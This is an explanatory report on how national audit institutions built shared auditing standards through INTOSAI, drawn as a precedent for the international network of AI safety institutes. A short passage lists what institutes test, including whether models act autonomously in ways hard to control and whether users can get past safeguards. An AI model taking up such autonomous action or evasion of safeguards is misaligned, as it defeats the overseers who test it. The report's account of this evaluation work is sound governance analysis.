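# Shared evaluation standards among national AI safety institutes, and the precedent of national audit institutions

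## What are national audit institutions and AI safety institutes?

A national audit institution, formally a supreme audit institution (SAI), is the public body that checks how a government raises and spends money. Nearly every country has one. An AI safety institute is a government office that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and researches how to test them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Both kinds of body do technical work that outsiders have to rely on, and both have formed an international association to make that work more alike across countries. The auditors founded theirs in 1953 and the institutes in 2024. The auditors' association has had time to succeed at some things and fail at others, so its record can help in judging what to expect from the institutes' association.

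### The work of an audit institution

The statutes of INTOSAI (2022), the International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions, define an audit institution as any public body that by law holds the highest auditing function of a state and exercises it independently, "with or without jurisdictional competence" (the power to judge). The body's name and internal organisation do not matter, so the definition covers institutions that have little in common besides this function.

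INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), the basis for its other auditing standards, describes an audit as a systematic and objective search for evidence on whether information or actual conditions match a set of criteria. Every audit has at least three parties: the auditor, the responsible party (usually the ministry or agency that runs what is being audited) and the intended users, such as parliament or the public. The criteria may come from statutes, professional standards or good practice, and the auditor should let the users see them.

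INTOSAI divides audits into three types. A financial audit checks whether an entity's accounts give a correct picture under the applicable reporting rules, for example whether a health ministry's year-end statement leaves out many unpaid bills. A compliance audit checks whether the entity followed the laws and rules that apply to it, such as whether the transport ministry put a road contract out to tender as procurement law required. A performance audit looks at economy, efficiency and effectiveness, such as whether a job-training scheme got people into work at a reasonable cost.

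These types also differ in who does the measuring. In a financial audit, the ministry draws up the accounts and the auditor tests them, which INTOSAI calls an attestation engagement. In a performance audit, the auditor normally chooses the subject and criteria and does the measuring too, which makes it a direct reporting engagement. Testing an AI model is closer to a performance audit, since the government tester typically picks the tests and runs them. This kind of work also leaves the most room for two competent bodies to reach different answers. The strongest assurance any audit can give is "reasonable" assurance, by which INTOSAI means high but not absolute.

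### Three legal models

Audit institutions fall into three broad legal families, which *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) calls the legislative, jurisdictional and board models. It is a joint study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), which supports audit institutions in developing countries.

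The United Kingdom is the standard example of the legislative model. An auditor general heads an independent office and reports to parliament, where a committee, often the Public Accounts Committee, presses the government on the findings. Such an office traditionally does not impose penalties, and the auditor's influence depends on publicity and on members of parliament who are willing to follow up on reports.

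France's court of accounts, the Cour des comptes, is both auditor and judge, and can hold officials personally liable for what they did with public money. In *Overview of the different models of SAIs*, Miller, a senior auditor at the French court, counts some fifty countries with such an institution and describes wide differences among them. Some order officials to repay the loss, others impose a fine, and some do either, depending on the case. Morocco's court can punish any breach of a management rule, whereas a French conviction requires either a serious offence with significant financial damage or proof of a personal interest. Italy's court has issued several hundred rulings and Brazil's several thousand, compared with dozens in most countries. According to OECD/IDI, a 2023 reform in France merged the older sanctioning rules into one regime for all public managers, with a dedicated litigation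 chamber and a new court of appeal.

Germany uses the third model, a collegiate board that makes decisions jointly and has no judicial powers. The board reports to parliament, much like a British-style office. OECD/IDI note that the literature often treats this model as a derivative of the other two. IDI's *What are SAIs* lists Japan, the Republic of Korea, Indonesia and the Netherlands in the same group.

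The families are only approximate. South Africa, Latvia and Thailand started from the parliamentary model and have recently given their auditors powers to sanction the misuse of public money, and several Latin American offices combine a court's jurisdiction with an Anglo-Saxon organisation. Institutions can also keep a borrowed rule after the country it came from has changed it. OECD/IDI mention one that copied the British rule that the auditor general served until retirement, and kept it after Britain moved to a single ten-year term in 2011.

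The important difference for international standards is how each country uses an auditor's findings. In the UK, findings become material for a parliamentary hearing, while in France they may become evidence in a case against a named official, who then has the procedural rights of a defendant. A standard for both countries needs wording that works in a parliamentary hearing and in court.

The International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI) is a voluntary association of national audit institutions. According to INTOSAI's *Members*, it has grown from 34 members to 195 full members, along with five associate and two affiliate members that do not vote. Its purposes include mutual support, exchanging knowledge and setting standards for public-sector auditing. A congress meets every three years, and each full member present has one vote, whatever the size of the country. Most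 resolutions need a simple majority, but changes to the statutes and endorsement of the strategic plan need two thirds. Between congresses, a governing board of 22 provides direction, and its seats should represent every region and all the main types of audit system. The Austrian court of audit provides the secretariat in Vienna. Members developed INTOSAI's auditing standards, the International Standards of Supreme Audit Institutions (ISSAIs), over several decades. National law takes precedence where it conflicts with these standards.

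### The work of an AI safety institute

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) examines the institutes that Britain, the United States and Japan had set up by early 2024. It describes them as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The institutes spent most of their effort on research, standards, and cooperation with companies and other governments, and all three involved evaluation.

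An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The British institute's early evaluations tested whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack, whether it could provide expert knowledge of chemistry and biology with harmful uses, whether it could take sequences of actions on its own in ways that people might find hard to control, and whether users could get past its safeguards. Scores depend a good deal on capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what the model can do when used well. Two institutes can give the same model the same questions and get different results because one spent longer on elicitation.

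An institute needs access to a model before it can test it. Most audit institutions work from a mandate in the constitution or in legislation, and INTOSAI counts unrestricted access to information among the principles of an auditor's independence, though governments respect it unevenly. An institute without regulatory powers has to negotiate access, which in the United States it does through agreements with individual companies. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) records that the American institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 to test models both before and after public release. The companies may hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar agreements from 2024 and have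 since renegotiated them. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that more than 40 assessments had been completed and that every major American developer now took part voluntarily. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 but had not published it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

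The British position is similar. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) stresses that developers in Britain grant access before release at their own discretion and can withdraw it, and that nobody has a duty to tell Parliament when a developer declines. Araujo and colleagues saw some leverage for the government, because a company that refuses a state body risks stricter rules later. They also recorded the worry that such a close relationship with industry might affect an institute's impartiality. Both points seem right, but they are in tension, because an institute that needs a developer's goodwill to test its next model has a reason to be careful about what it publishes on the last one.

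The institutes differ in their roles and their place in government. Britain's, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), sits in the science and technology ministry and mainly does testing and research. The American institute belongs to the Commerce Department and developed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. Its remit includes writing guidelines and helping industry write voluntary standards, and it also tests models. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff were informally answering to a White House office. Japan's institute planned from the start to draw on evaluations from partners abroad and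 to do no research and development of its own.

Unlike the other institutes, the European Union's AI Office is a regulator. It enforces the EU's AI Act across the European market, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the network of model evaluators it was assembling as primarily a means of enforcement. The institutes therefore face a problem similar to the auditors' problem with London and Paris. A test result that serves as technical advice in Britain could help a regulator in Brussels build a case against a company, and the company will know this when it decides what to share and with whom.

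These bodies meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which until December 2025 was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists ten members:

- in Europe: the United Kingdom, France and the European Union
- in Asia and the Pacific: Japan, Singapore, the Republic of Korea and Australia
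- in North America: the United States and Canada
- in Africa: Kenya

France therefore takes part both on its own and through the European Union. China is not a member. Kenya is the only African member, and *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) said that each of the other nine members already had a dedicated institute.

Britain coordinates the Network, whose members exchange knowledge about evaluation, test models together and write guidance. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they completed their first best-practice document in July 2026. The British government describes the Network's purpose as shared scientific understanding and internationally recognised approaches to measurement, but NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) adds that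 American participation is meant to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. INTOSAI, by contrast, is non-political under its statutes and admits the audit institution of any United Nations member state.

### Five degrees of convergence

National bodies can work in similar ways to very different degrees, and people often use "common standards" without saying which degree they mean. It helps to distinguish five, each of which requires something different of the national body.

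1. Common vocabulary: the body must use the same words as its counterparts for the same things.
2. Common method: it must carry out its audits or tests by agreed procedures, including some that it would not have chosen.
3. Exchange of findings: it must give foreign counterparts its results, with enough of the working for them to judge what the results are worth.
4. Peer review: it must open its own practices and files to examiners from bodies of the same kind abroad.
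5. Mutual recognition: it must accept another country's test, inspection or certificate and not repeat the work.

Shared terms are the easiest to adopt. INTOSAI lists "a common language for public sector auditing" as something its standards provide, and a body can take up a shared term without changing much else. Shared methods are harder, and there is a gap between adoption, in which a body formally declares a standard to be its own, and implementation, in which its staff work by it. State and company secrets hinder exchange. Mutual recognition is the hardest, because a body that relies on a foreign result has to answer at home for work it did not do.

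Cooperation need not follow this order. Two institutes may exchange findings long before they agree on a method. Some projects also combine shared methods with the exchange of findings. Auditors sometimes run parallel audits, in which national audit institutions separately audit the same subject at about the same time and within a shared framework. In a joint testing exercise, several AI safety institutes test the same models and compare their methods and findings.

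Companies have their own reasons to want the higher degrees. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that developers will not want to arrange access separately for every institute, supply the same information repeatedly or wait through repeated tests that produce the same evidence. With ten members in the Network, that burden could already be heavy. Duplication is also useful, though, because a second team sometimes catches what the first one missed.

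Governments could try to set common standards by treaty, with binding duties to share results or to accept them. National audit institutions built theirs through a voluntary association, and national law takes precedence over its rules. AI safety institutes have so far taken a similar approach, with far fewer members and much less time. It is still unclear how much independent national bodies can achieve without a treaty.

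## How did audit institutions with different legal systems agree on common standards?

National audit institutions took sixty years from their first meeting to agree on a text that defines what it means to follow their common standards. They began with what every auditor needs from its government, above all independence, and turned to auditing methods later. At each step they let national law take precedence and let each institution choose its types of audit according to its mandate. A court of accounts and a parliamentary auditor could therefore agree on how to gather evidence without deciding whose system was better.

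### Independence before methods

INTOSAI held its first congress in Havana in 1953. Its timeline lists 29 audit institutions as its first full members, along with five observers, while its membership page gives a starting figure of 34 members. The agenda had sixteen themes, including the independence of audit institutions and how to guarantee it, and the next congress, in Brussels, returned to that subject. The association had little formal organization in these years. Cuba's audit institution hosted the secretariat at first, and the Austrian court of audit took it over on an interim basis in the 1960s. The members did not adopt standing orders or make Vienna the permanent seat until 1968.

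In 1977 a congress of 95 audit institutions adopted the Lima Declaration, on which INTOSAI's auditing principles still build. Its central idea, according to INTOSAI (2025), is that auditors can be objective and effective only if they are independent of the bodies they audit and protected from outside influence. According to INTOSAI's *Principles of jurisdictional activities of SAIs* (2019), the declaration also covered work relevant to the courts of accounts, namely the auditor's role in identifying who was responsible for a loss and in making compensation possible.

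Independence was a good subject to start with because a declaration about it mainly places demands on governments rather than on the auditors who sign it. An audit institution could vote for the Lima Declaration without changing how it worked, then cite it in a dispute with its own finance ministry.

Working out the principle in detail still took years. In 1998 INTOSAI's Governing Board set up a task force to examine the independence of audit institutions and recommend realistic improvements. The task force presented eight core principles in March 2001, and the congress adopted the Mexico Declaration on independence in 2007. The United Nations General Assembly later took note of both declarations with appreciation. INTOSAI recorded at its 2013 congress that the Assembly had encouraged states to apply them "in a manner consistent with their national structures", which left room for differences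 in national law. Auditors could cite the declarations to argue for independence, but the declarations did not guarantee it. INTOSAI's *Circular 76*, which contains the minutes of a board meeting in November 2014, reports that 40 per cent of the institutions in a global survey had experienced interference with their independence.

### One framework out of many texts

Work on common methods began in the mid-1980s, when INTOSAI created separate committees for auditing standards, accounting standards and internal control. The resulting INTOSAI Auditing Standards were general, and members could combine them with whatever else they used. According to an INTOSAI survey conducted between 2005 and 2007, three quarters of all audit institutions used them, often together with private-sector standards.

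A more systematic effort started with INTOSAI's first strategic plan, which the Budapest congress adopted in 2004. The plan made professional standards the first of four goals and created a Professional Standards Committee, whose steering group first met in 2005. The committee's review of its own work, *Evaluation and recommendations to improve INTOSAI's standard setting* (2014), describes this period.

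The committee took every document on auditing that a congress had already endorsed, added the private sector's standards for financial audits, and placed them all in one numbered framework under a new name, the ISSAIs, without renegotiating their content. A smaller category held guidance on good governance. The 2007 congress in Mexico City approved the framework. Members had little reason to object because they had already voted for most of the contents. The method was quick, but the texts came from different authors and decades, and the committee did not make them consistent before combining them.

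The 2010 congress in Johannesburg filled many of the framework's gaps with 38 more documents, and the framework covered financial, compliance and performance audits for the first time. The congress also approved a written procedure for making standards, which INTOSAI calls its due process. In the South Africa Declaration, all members agreed to use the framework as a common frame of reference, to measure their own performance and guidance against it, and to implement the standards in line with their mandates and national laws.

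That last condition made unanimity possible, because the head of an audit institution could vote for the declaration knowing that any standard in conflict with national law would not apply. It also limits how much agreement the unanimous vote shows. Nobody had yet defined how much of the framework an institution had to follow before it could tell its parliament that it followed INTOSAI's standards.

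### What ISSAI 100 requires

A harmonisation project compared the old auditing standards with the guidelines of 2010 and condensed them into four texts, which the Beijing congress endorsed in 2013. ISSAI 100 sets out the fundamental principles for all public-sector audits, and ISSAI 200, 300 and 400 develop them for financial, performance and compliance audits respectively. ISSAI 100 was also the first text in the framework to define what authority the standards have.

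ISSAI 100 states that its principles "in no way override national laws, regulations or mandates" and do not prevent an institution from doing work that the standards fail to cover. Each institution may decide, based on its mandate, which standards apply to it and which audits to carry out. ISSAI 100 also recognises that in some countries the audit institution is a court of judges with authority over public officials, and that such a court may issue legally binding reports or judicial decisions. A report to the British parliament and a ruling by the audit court in Paris therefore both count as ways of reporting what an audit found, and the earlier steps of the audit can be the same.

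ISSAI 100 offers three ways to use the principles. An institution can write its own standards on the basis of them, adopt national standards that are consistent with them, or adopt the ISSAIs themselves. The choice determines what an auditor may write in a report:

- An institution with its own or national standards may describe them as "based on" or "consistent with" INTOSAI's principles only if they "fully comply with all relevant principles" in ISSAI 100, 200, 300 and 400.
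- An institution that has adopted the ISSAIs may state that it conducted an audit in accordance with them, but the auditor must then comply with every ISSAI relevant to that audit.

Suppose an audit office examines whether a school-building programme gave good value. If it uses national standards, those standards must contain all the relevant principles, and the auditor must follow them. If it uses the ISSAIs, the auditor must meet every requirement in INTOSAI's detailed standards for performance audits. An office that finds the ISSAIs too demanding can use national standards and still make a truthful, though weaker, claim. The wording of the claim shows a foreign reader which option the office chose.

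Even the weaker claim requires the institution as a whole to have procedures for ethics, a system of quality management and a way of making sure that its staff are competent. INTOSAI added the text on competence in 2022, and its current requirements on quality management took effect at the start of 2025.

The auditor then has to reach a common understanding of the terms with the audited body, study how that body works, assess the risks of error and fraud, and plan the work around them. The evidence must be enough to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable, and the auditor has to check preliminary findings by discussing them with the audited body. The files must be detailed enough for an experienced auditor who knows nothing about the case to understand what the team did and why it reached its conclusions. If the team relies on another auditor or an expert, it must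 obtain evidence of that person's competence and independence and of the quality of the work. The institution alone remains responsible for its opinion.

Two institutions can meet all these requirements and still reach different conclusions. ISSAI 100 treats an error as material if knowing about it would probably influence the decisions of the people who use the report, and it leaves that assessment to the auditor's professional judgement. A parliamentary committee and a panel of judges may well care about different errors. Each institution also declares its own compliance, and ISSAI 100 does not require an outside body to confirm it. The 2013 agreement therefore gave members a common account of how to conduct an audit and a common meaning for the claim to have done so, but it did not require identical practice.

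### Borrowing from the private sector

Much of what a financial auditor does is the same whether the accounts belong to a ministry or a company, and the private profession already had detailed rules for it. These rules, the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), come from a board that the International Federation of Accountants established. Between 2002 and 2004 INTOSAI decided to work with that board. INTOSAI's experts took part in a project to clarify the ISAs and wrote practice notes explaining how the standards apply to public bodies.

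INTOSAI calls the resulting policy the dual approach. INTOSAI uses other organisations' standards as far as possible, writes additional texts where public auditors have special needs, and tries to influence the outside standards on points that matter to its members. The membership survey of 2005 to 2007 supported this policy. The institutions agreed that public and private auditing differ and wanted INTOSAI to concentrate on the differences.

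By 2014 the framework contained 78 ISSAIs, and 37 of them were ISAs with practice notes. Of the other 41, groups under INTOSAI's Knowledge Sharing Committee had written 22, temporary project groups 12, the permanent subcommittees for financial, performance and compliance auditing six, and the Capacity Building Committee one. Without the borrowed ISAs, volunteers would have had to write almost twice as many texts. Borrowing probably also spared the members an argument over whose national manual for financial audits should become the model.

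The public sector needs more than the ISAs because an audit institution usually has a wider task than checking accounts. INTOSAI's *GUID 2900 Guidance to the financial auditing standards* (2021) explains that laws, ministerial directives or resolutions of the legislature may add to an auditor's duties. A ministry's accounts can be accurate and still record a payment that parliament never authorised, or spending on a programme that achieved nothing. INTOSAI therefore wrote its own requirements for compliance and performance audits. The ISAs refer to INTOSAI's texts as one place where a public auditor's wider duties may be defined.

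The ISAs and the ISSAIs now set the same requirements for financial audits, and an auditor may cite either. INTOSAI treats the ISAs as an indivisible set, so an institution that adopts only some of them cannot claim to follow them. INTOSAI no longer reproduces the text of the ISAs and directs readers to the accountants' website, where it is free. It still gives each ISA a number in its own framework, so ISA 200, for example, is listed as ISSAI 2200.

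INTOSAI gives up some control by adopting outside standards. Its procedure treats a change in an outside standard as an editorial matter, which needs no public consultation among audit institutions. If the accountants' board withdraws a standard, INTOSAI's version lapses immediately. Members have accepted in advance rules that an outside body will write, and they can only try to influence that body while it drafts. This seems worthwhile for financial auditing, because the outside standards were mature and widely used. An association with no such standards to adopt would have to write much more itself, which would leave more room for disagreement.

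### The evaluation of 2014

By 2013 INTOSAI had the comprehensive set of standards it wanted, but the set had become hard to manage. The Professional Standards Committee, then chaired by Denmark, began an evaluation. It surveyed 155 people who had recently helped make standards, compared INTOSAI's procedures with those of three other standard-setters, and interviewed outside partners. It also asked the INTOSAI Development Initiative how well the standards served the auditors who applied them. Because the survey respondents were insiders, their criticism is more credible on how the committees worked than on what ordinary auditors thought.

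The evaluation's July 2014 draft lists ten challenges, the most serious of which was inconsistency. Different groups often answered the same technical question differently. In some cases, a group deliberately drafted text that contradicted another group's standard that the congress had already endorsed.

The organisation of the work made this likely. Three committees could approve standards, and no one had the power to plan the framework as a whole. The committees' steering groups usually met once a year, so in practice the drafters decided what a text contained. The chair of INTOSAI's Professional Standards Committee alone decided how to classify and number each document, which the committee itself considered incompatible with independent standard-setting. Working groups wrote the standards they felt able to write, and gave little thought to what it would cost an audit office to apply them.

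Rotating committee chairs also made it hard to retain knowledge. An audit institution that chaired a committee normally did so for six to nine years and paid for the secretariat itself. When it left, the secretariat closed and much of the knowledge was lost. Denmark's secretariat was due to close in 2016. Only 40 to 50 people in the organisation had experience of the work and knew the full set of standards well. The evaluation, which also used the words "elitist" and "technocratic", warned that other members might come to see them as "closed clubs".

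The evaluation compared five possible reforms with the existing arrangements, which cost the members an estimated €1.97 million a year, nearly all of it in staff time. The figures below are the estimated annual cost of each reform and the number of the ten challenges it would solve, ease or leave unsolved.

| Reform | Annual cost | Solved | Eased | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer coordination by committee chairs | €2.05 million | 0 | 2 | 8 |
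| A stronger Professional Standards Committee | €2.22 million | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Common solutions within INTOSAI | €2.16 million | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A professional standard-setter | €1.91 million | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| A separate standards organisation | €1.91 million | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The committee recommended common solutions within INTOSAI, although on these numbers a professional standard-setter, with its own board and secretariat, looks like the best choice. It would have solved the most problems and cost less than doing nothing. Money was one reason for the committee's decision. The professional body would have needed about €298,000 a year from INTOSAI's central budget, which meant doubling the membership fee, while the recommended reform needed €20,000. Until then the central budget had contributed nothing to developing the standards, although the evaluation valued the work members had donated over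 the years at €15 million or more.

The other reason was political. An independent board would have issued standards without a vote of the congress, and its small membership would have displaced the open, voluntary groups that members were used to. The professional option left only this challenge unsolved. INTOSAI's members were evidently willing to lend each other expert staff worth millions of euros, but a much smaller compulsory payment was a serious obstacle. Other voluntary associations may face the same difficulty if they plan their standards work around a central budget.

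The committee took six recommendations to the Governing Board in November 2014, in substance those of the July draft:

1. a permanent committee for professional matters
2. a common forum of experts for the whole framework
3. a separate advisory group
4. a stronger due process, with better oversight by the board
5. shared support staff
6. long-term goals for standard-setting

The board responded cautiously. According to the minutes, it took note of the evaluation and said the recommendations needed more specific proposals. It supported an informal forum of experts and expected a proposal for a revised procedure. It left the questions of the permanent committee, the shared staff and the long-term goals to the people preparing the next strategic plan.

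### How a draft becomes a standard

The informal forum became the Forum for INTOSAI Professional Pronouncements (FIPP), the most important of the reforms. The three committee chairs select its experts after an open call for nominations, and the experts must act in the interest of the whole membership. According to *Improving the Professional Pronouncements Framework* (Sørensen, 2016), the first 15 experts faced a framework that would contain some 93 documents and 3,100 pages by the end of 2016, and it was often unclear which documents an auditor had to follow.

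FIPP proposed sorting the documents into three groups, and the 2016 congress was to endorse the new arrangement. INTOSAI principles now describe the role of an audit institution and what it needs to function, the ISSAIs contain the auditing requirements, and guidance documents offer optional help. Many texts on particular subjects, which had carried ISSAI numbers, moved into the optional group. Sørensen, who worked in the committee's Danish secretariat, presented this as a way to make compliance easier, because institutions had fewer standards to implement. The change made claims of compliance clearer, but those claims also covered fewer standards.

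A revised due process took effect at the same congress. Under INTOSAI's rules, every project must first appear in a strategic development plan. Anyone, member or not, may suggest additions to the plan, and INTOSAI consults the public on it at least every three years. Once in the plan, a project goes through four stages.

The first stage is the project proposal. Before anyone drafts a standard, a working group has to assess whether it is needed, which differences among audit institutions it must accommodate, and whether an existing standard from another organisation would do. The group therefore considers legal differences from the beginning, when the plan is still easy to change. FIPP decides whether the project should go ahead and which category and number the document will have.

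The working group next prepares an exposure draft, a version for public comment. Depending on the project, it may consult institutions from different national settings and ask auditors to try out the text in real audits. One FIPP member stays in contact with the group throughout. When FIPP is satisfied with the draft's quality and with how the group has dealt with overlaps, INTOSAI publishes the draft, normally for 90 days. Anyone may comment in Arabic, English, French, German or Spanish.

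Within 30 days of the deadline, the group posts the comments online. It revises the text into an endorsement version, explains how it dealt with the comments, and considers with FIPP whether the changes are large enough to require another consultation. FIPP has to approve this version too, and the text must then be translated into all five languages.

In the final stage, the committee chairs assure the Governing Board that the group has followed the procedure, and the board refers the document to the congress for endorsement. The congress can in principle refuse, but by then FIPP has approved the project three times and members have had months to object. Most of the agreement has to come earlier, in the working group and the consultation.

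Minor changes go through a shorter process without public comment. To withdraw a text that INTOSAI itself wrote, a working group needs FIPP's approval, a public consultation and the board's confirmation.

The procedure gives every member a chance to be heard, but it is easier to use for those who work in one of INTOSAI's official languages. At the 2014 board meeting, Russia's audit institution asked INTOSAI to make more use of Russian and offered to pay for translations, and China's then argued for Chinese. The official languages are still the same five. The procedure is also slow because the congress meets only every three years. This suits auditing, whose basic tasks change little from decade to decade. AI developers often replace their models within months, so a procedure this slow could work for general principles of testing but probably not for the tests themselves.

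### Separate principles for courts

INTOSAI soon had to use its reformed procedure to address the largest legal difference among its members. Its *Justification statement* (2019), which argued for a new text, counted more than 50 audit institutions with judicial activities, or 26 per cent of the total. INTOSAI's existing documents mentioned these powers in scattered passages but contained no set of principles for judges to follow. The ISSAIs could not easily provide one, because they cover how to audit an organisation, and an ordinary audit does not make anyone personally liable.

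The courts had begun to organise by then. In November 2014 the Governing Board approved a subgroup for them, which started work as a forum in 2015. The forum drafted principles for judicial work and negotiated the text with FIPP. The fourth draft, INTOSAI's *Fundamental principles of jurisdictional activities of SAIs* (2018), still described the document as a standard, but the final version, INTOSAI-P 50 (2019), is classed as principles. An audit institution has to comply with the relevant standards (ISSAIs) before it can claim to follow them, whereas INTOSAI only encourages courts to apply INTOSAI-P 50 in a way that suits their circumstances.

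The text contains twelve principles in three groups. Under the principles on the legal framework, national law should define who is liable and for what, protect the independence of the members who judge cases, give the institution access to information, set a time limit for bringing a case and allow an appeal. A court of accounts can meet these principles only if parliament has passed the necessary law.

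Another group of principles covers how the institution organises itself. The institution must give the accused official a fair trial, with prompt notice of the accusation, time to prepare a defence and access to the documents the judges have. No one who took part in investigating a case may judge it. The institution must also ensure that its judgments take effect, and it may not impose two penalties of the same kind for one irregularity. The remaining principles cover the proceedings, including quality control, judgment within a reasonable time and communication to the public.

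These rules protect an individual. If the judges lack independence or the official does not get a fair hearing, an appeal court may annul the judgment, which cannot happen to a poor audit report. Audit offices that hold no trials, such as the UK's, do not need most of these rules. Putting them in a separate document allowed INTOSAI to be strict about trials without imposing court procedure on those offices, and the courts could continue to use the same ISSAIs as everyone else for their audits. Miller describes INTOSAI-P 50 as a reference both for institutions that already have judicial powers and for those that may acquire them, as some parliamentary-type offices recently have.

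The forum became an organisation called JURISAI, the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions with Jurisdictional Functions. It presented itself to the Governing Board in 2023 and submitted its statutes and strategic plan a year later. Du's *Key Adoptions, Endorsements, and Appointments Made at INCOSAI XXV* reports that the 2025 congress in Egypt amended INTOSAI's statutes to recognise JURISAI as a related entity. France's court of accounts holds the presidency and Morocco's runs the secretariat.

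A separate organisation for courts could in time divide INTOSAI's members. JURISAI has reduced that risk by letting institutions without judicial powers join as observers or associate members, and INTOSAI has tied JURISAI to the common strategic plan. The courts belonged to INTOSAI for decades before they obtained their own principles and then a formal place for their organisation. In the meantime, they signed the same declarations as the other members. INTOSAI was able to write common standards before resolving its deepest legal division, although it had to return to that division later.

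### What the reforms have left undone

INTOSAI has carried out part of the 2014 programme. FIPP is now a permanent body, one gatekeeper has replaced three, and optional guidance no longer looks like a standard. The advisory side has changed less. The evaluation had called for a broader group that included auditors and users of audit reports. INTOSAI's *PSC Terms of Reference* (2017), a post-reform draft, names the International Federation of Accountants, the Institute of Internal Auditors and the World Bank as advisory partners, the same three that had previously attended as observers. INTOSAI has also been slow to add shared staff. In May 2023 a draft of its next development plan still called for a professional support function, partly because standard-setting requires people with technical skill and a command of an official language, whom many institutions cannot easily spare.

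According to the same draft, the texts are still inconsistent. Different teams wrote them over many years, some of the content is out of date, and the declarations of Lima and Mexico overlap with two later documents on the role of audit institutions. Some guidance recommends methods that do not match those in the standards. The plan proposes five initiatives to address this: a common terminology, a consolidated set of principles, clearer ISSAIs, a better approach to guidance, and a digital version of the whole framework.

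INTOSAI's members have to agree on terminology before they can start revising the ISSAIs. In 2023, the definitions that auditors had to apply were still scattered across the individual standards, with no single list. INTOSAI had owned an online glossary with more than 8,000 entries since at least 2014, but it was a tool for translators. INTOSAI wrote thousands of pages of common standards without completing a shared vocabulary, even though that may be the easiest thing for national bodies to adopt.

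INTOSAI first drafted the plan to cover 2023 to 2025, and it now runs to 2028. The 2025 congress endorsed the plan's implementation and the Professional Standards Committee's work plans for 2026 to 2028.

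## Do audit institutions follow the standards they adopted?

Nearly every audit institution has adopted INTOSAI's standards, the ISSAIs, but far fewer follow them in their audits. In IDI's *Global SAI Stocktaking Report 2023* (2023), 97 per cent of institutions reported adopting the ISSAIs in some form. When assessors examined institutions' audit practices, only 48 per cent met the benchmark for performance audits, 25 per cent for financial audits and 16 per cent for compliance audits.

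### Two kinds of evidence

IDI reports on the world's audit institutions every three years. For the 2023 report, 166 of them answered a questionnaire with 170 main questions. IDI compared the answers with other data, mainly assessments under the SAI Performance Measurement Framework, a tool that INTOSAI developed and owns.

The survey records what institutions report about themselves, but in an assessment under the framework, assessors read audit files and compare them with the ISSAIs. For example, they might check whether the team auditing a ministry's accounts assessed the risk of error before choosing which payments to test. They score each component from 0 to 4, then use a conversion table to turn the component scores into a score for a broader indicator, such as the financial audit process. IDI treats a score of 3 as the benchmark for good practice.

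An institution can assess itself or ask peers or outside experts to do it. Ukraine chose outsiders. IDI's *INTOSAI Development Initiative and Partners Launch Effort to Strengthen the Accounting Chamber* (2026) announced that IDI and the audit institutions of the United Kingdom and Norway would assess Ukraine's audit institution. Independent reviewers can then check whether the assessors used the framework properly. IDI (2026) counted 84 favourable reviews by the end of 2025.

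The assessments are better evidence of practice than the survey, but they cover fewer institutions. If all 166 survey respondents answered the question on adoption, 97 per cent is about 161 institutions. The figures on practice come from a non-random sample of the 108 assessments that existed in 2023. The report's chapter on audit quality does not give the size of the sample, but 25 per cent of it is at most 27 institutions. IDI recommends an assessment every four or five years, so some institutions may have improved since theirs.

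IDI told its board in November 2025 that the next stocktaking report, with newer figures, would be ready towards the end of 2026 (IDI, 2026). It was still collecting responses at the next board meeting in March 2026, according to the minutes (IDI, 2026).

### From adoption to the audit file

The 97 per cent combines two ways of adopting the standards. According to IDI's *Increased focus on quality is needed to enable effective audit practices*, a chapter of the 2023 report, 62 per cent of institutions had made the relevant ISSAIs their authoritative standards. Another 35 per cent, or about 58 institutions, used national standards or their own, which they described as based on the ISSAIs.

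INTOSAI's rules allow both direct adoption of the ISSAIs and national standards based on them, so the difference between 97 and 62 per cent does not measure non-compliance. Some of the institutions in the smaller group have well-developed national rules. In the Pacific, for instance, 44 per cent of institutions use national standards based on the ISSAIs, which IDI attributes partly to American territories that follow the US government's Yellow Book auditing standards. Direct adoption is most common in English-speaking Africa, at 96 per cent. The survey does not check whether an institution's own standards meet the conditions that ISSAI 100 sets for describing them as based on the ISSAIs.

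Adoption is also less complete for each type of audit. For financial audits, 54 per cent of institutions had adopted the ISSAIs directly, 18 per cent had national standards consistent with them and 17 per cent had standards based on them, for a total of 89 per cent. The total for compliance audits was 84 per cent.

IDI recommends several steps for institutions that decide to adopt the standards, including studying the reasons for adoption, establishing a legal basis, issuing an order from the head of the institution, notifying the public and planning the implementation. It found that only five institutions had taken every step and 24 per cent had taken none. Just 21 per cent, about 35 institutions, had drawn up an implementation plan, and most of the others had decided which standards applied without setting a timetable for changing how staff worked.

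The assessments under the Performance Measurement Framework cover the next stages. The table gives the share of assessed institutions that met the benchmark.

| What assessors examined | Financial audit | Compliance audit | Performance audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit standards and manuals | 70% | 52% | 70% |
| Planning | 26% | 21% | 36% |
| Carrying out the audit | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| Reporting | 35% | 31% | 61% |
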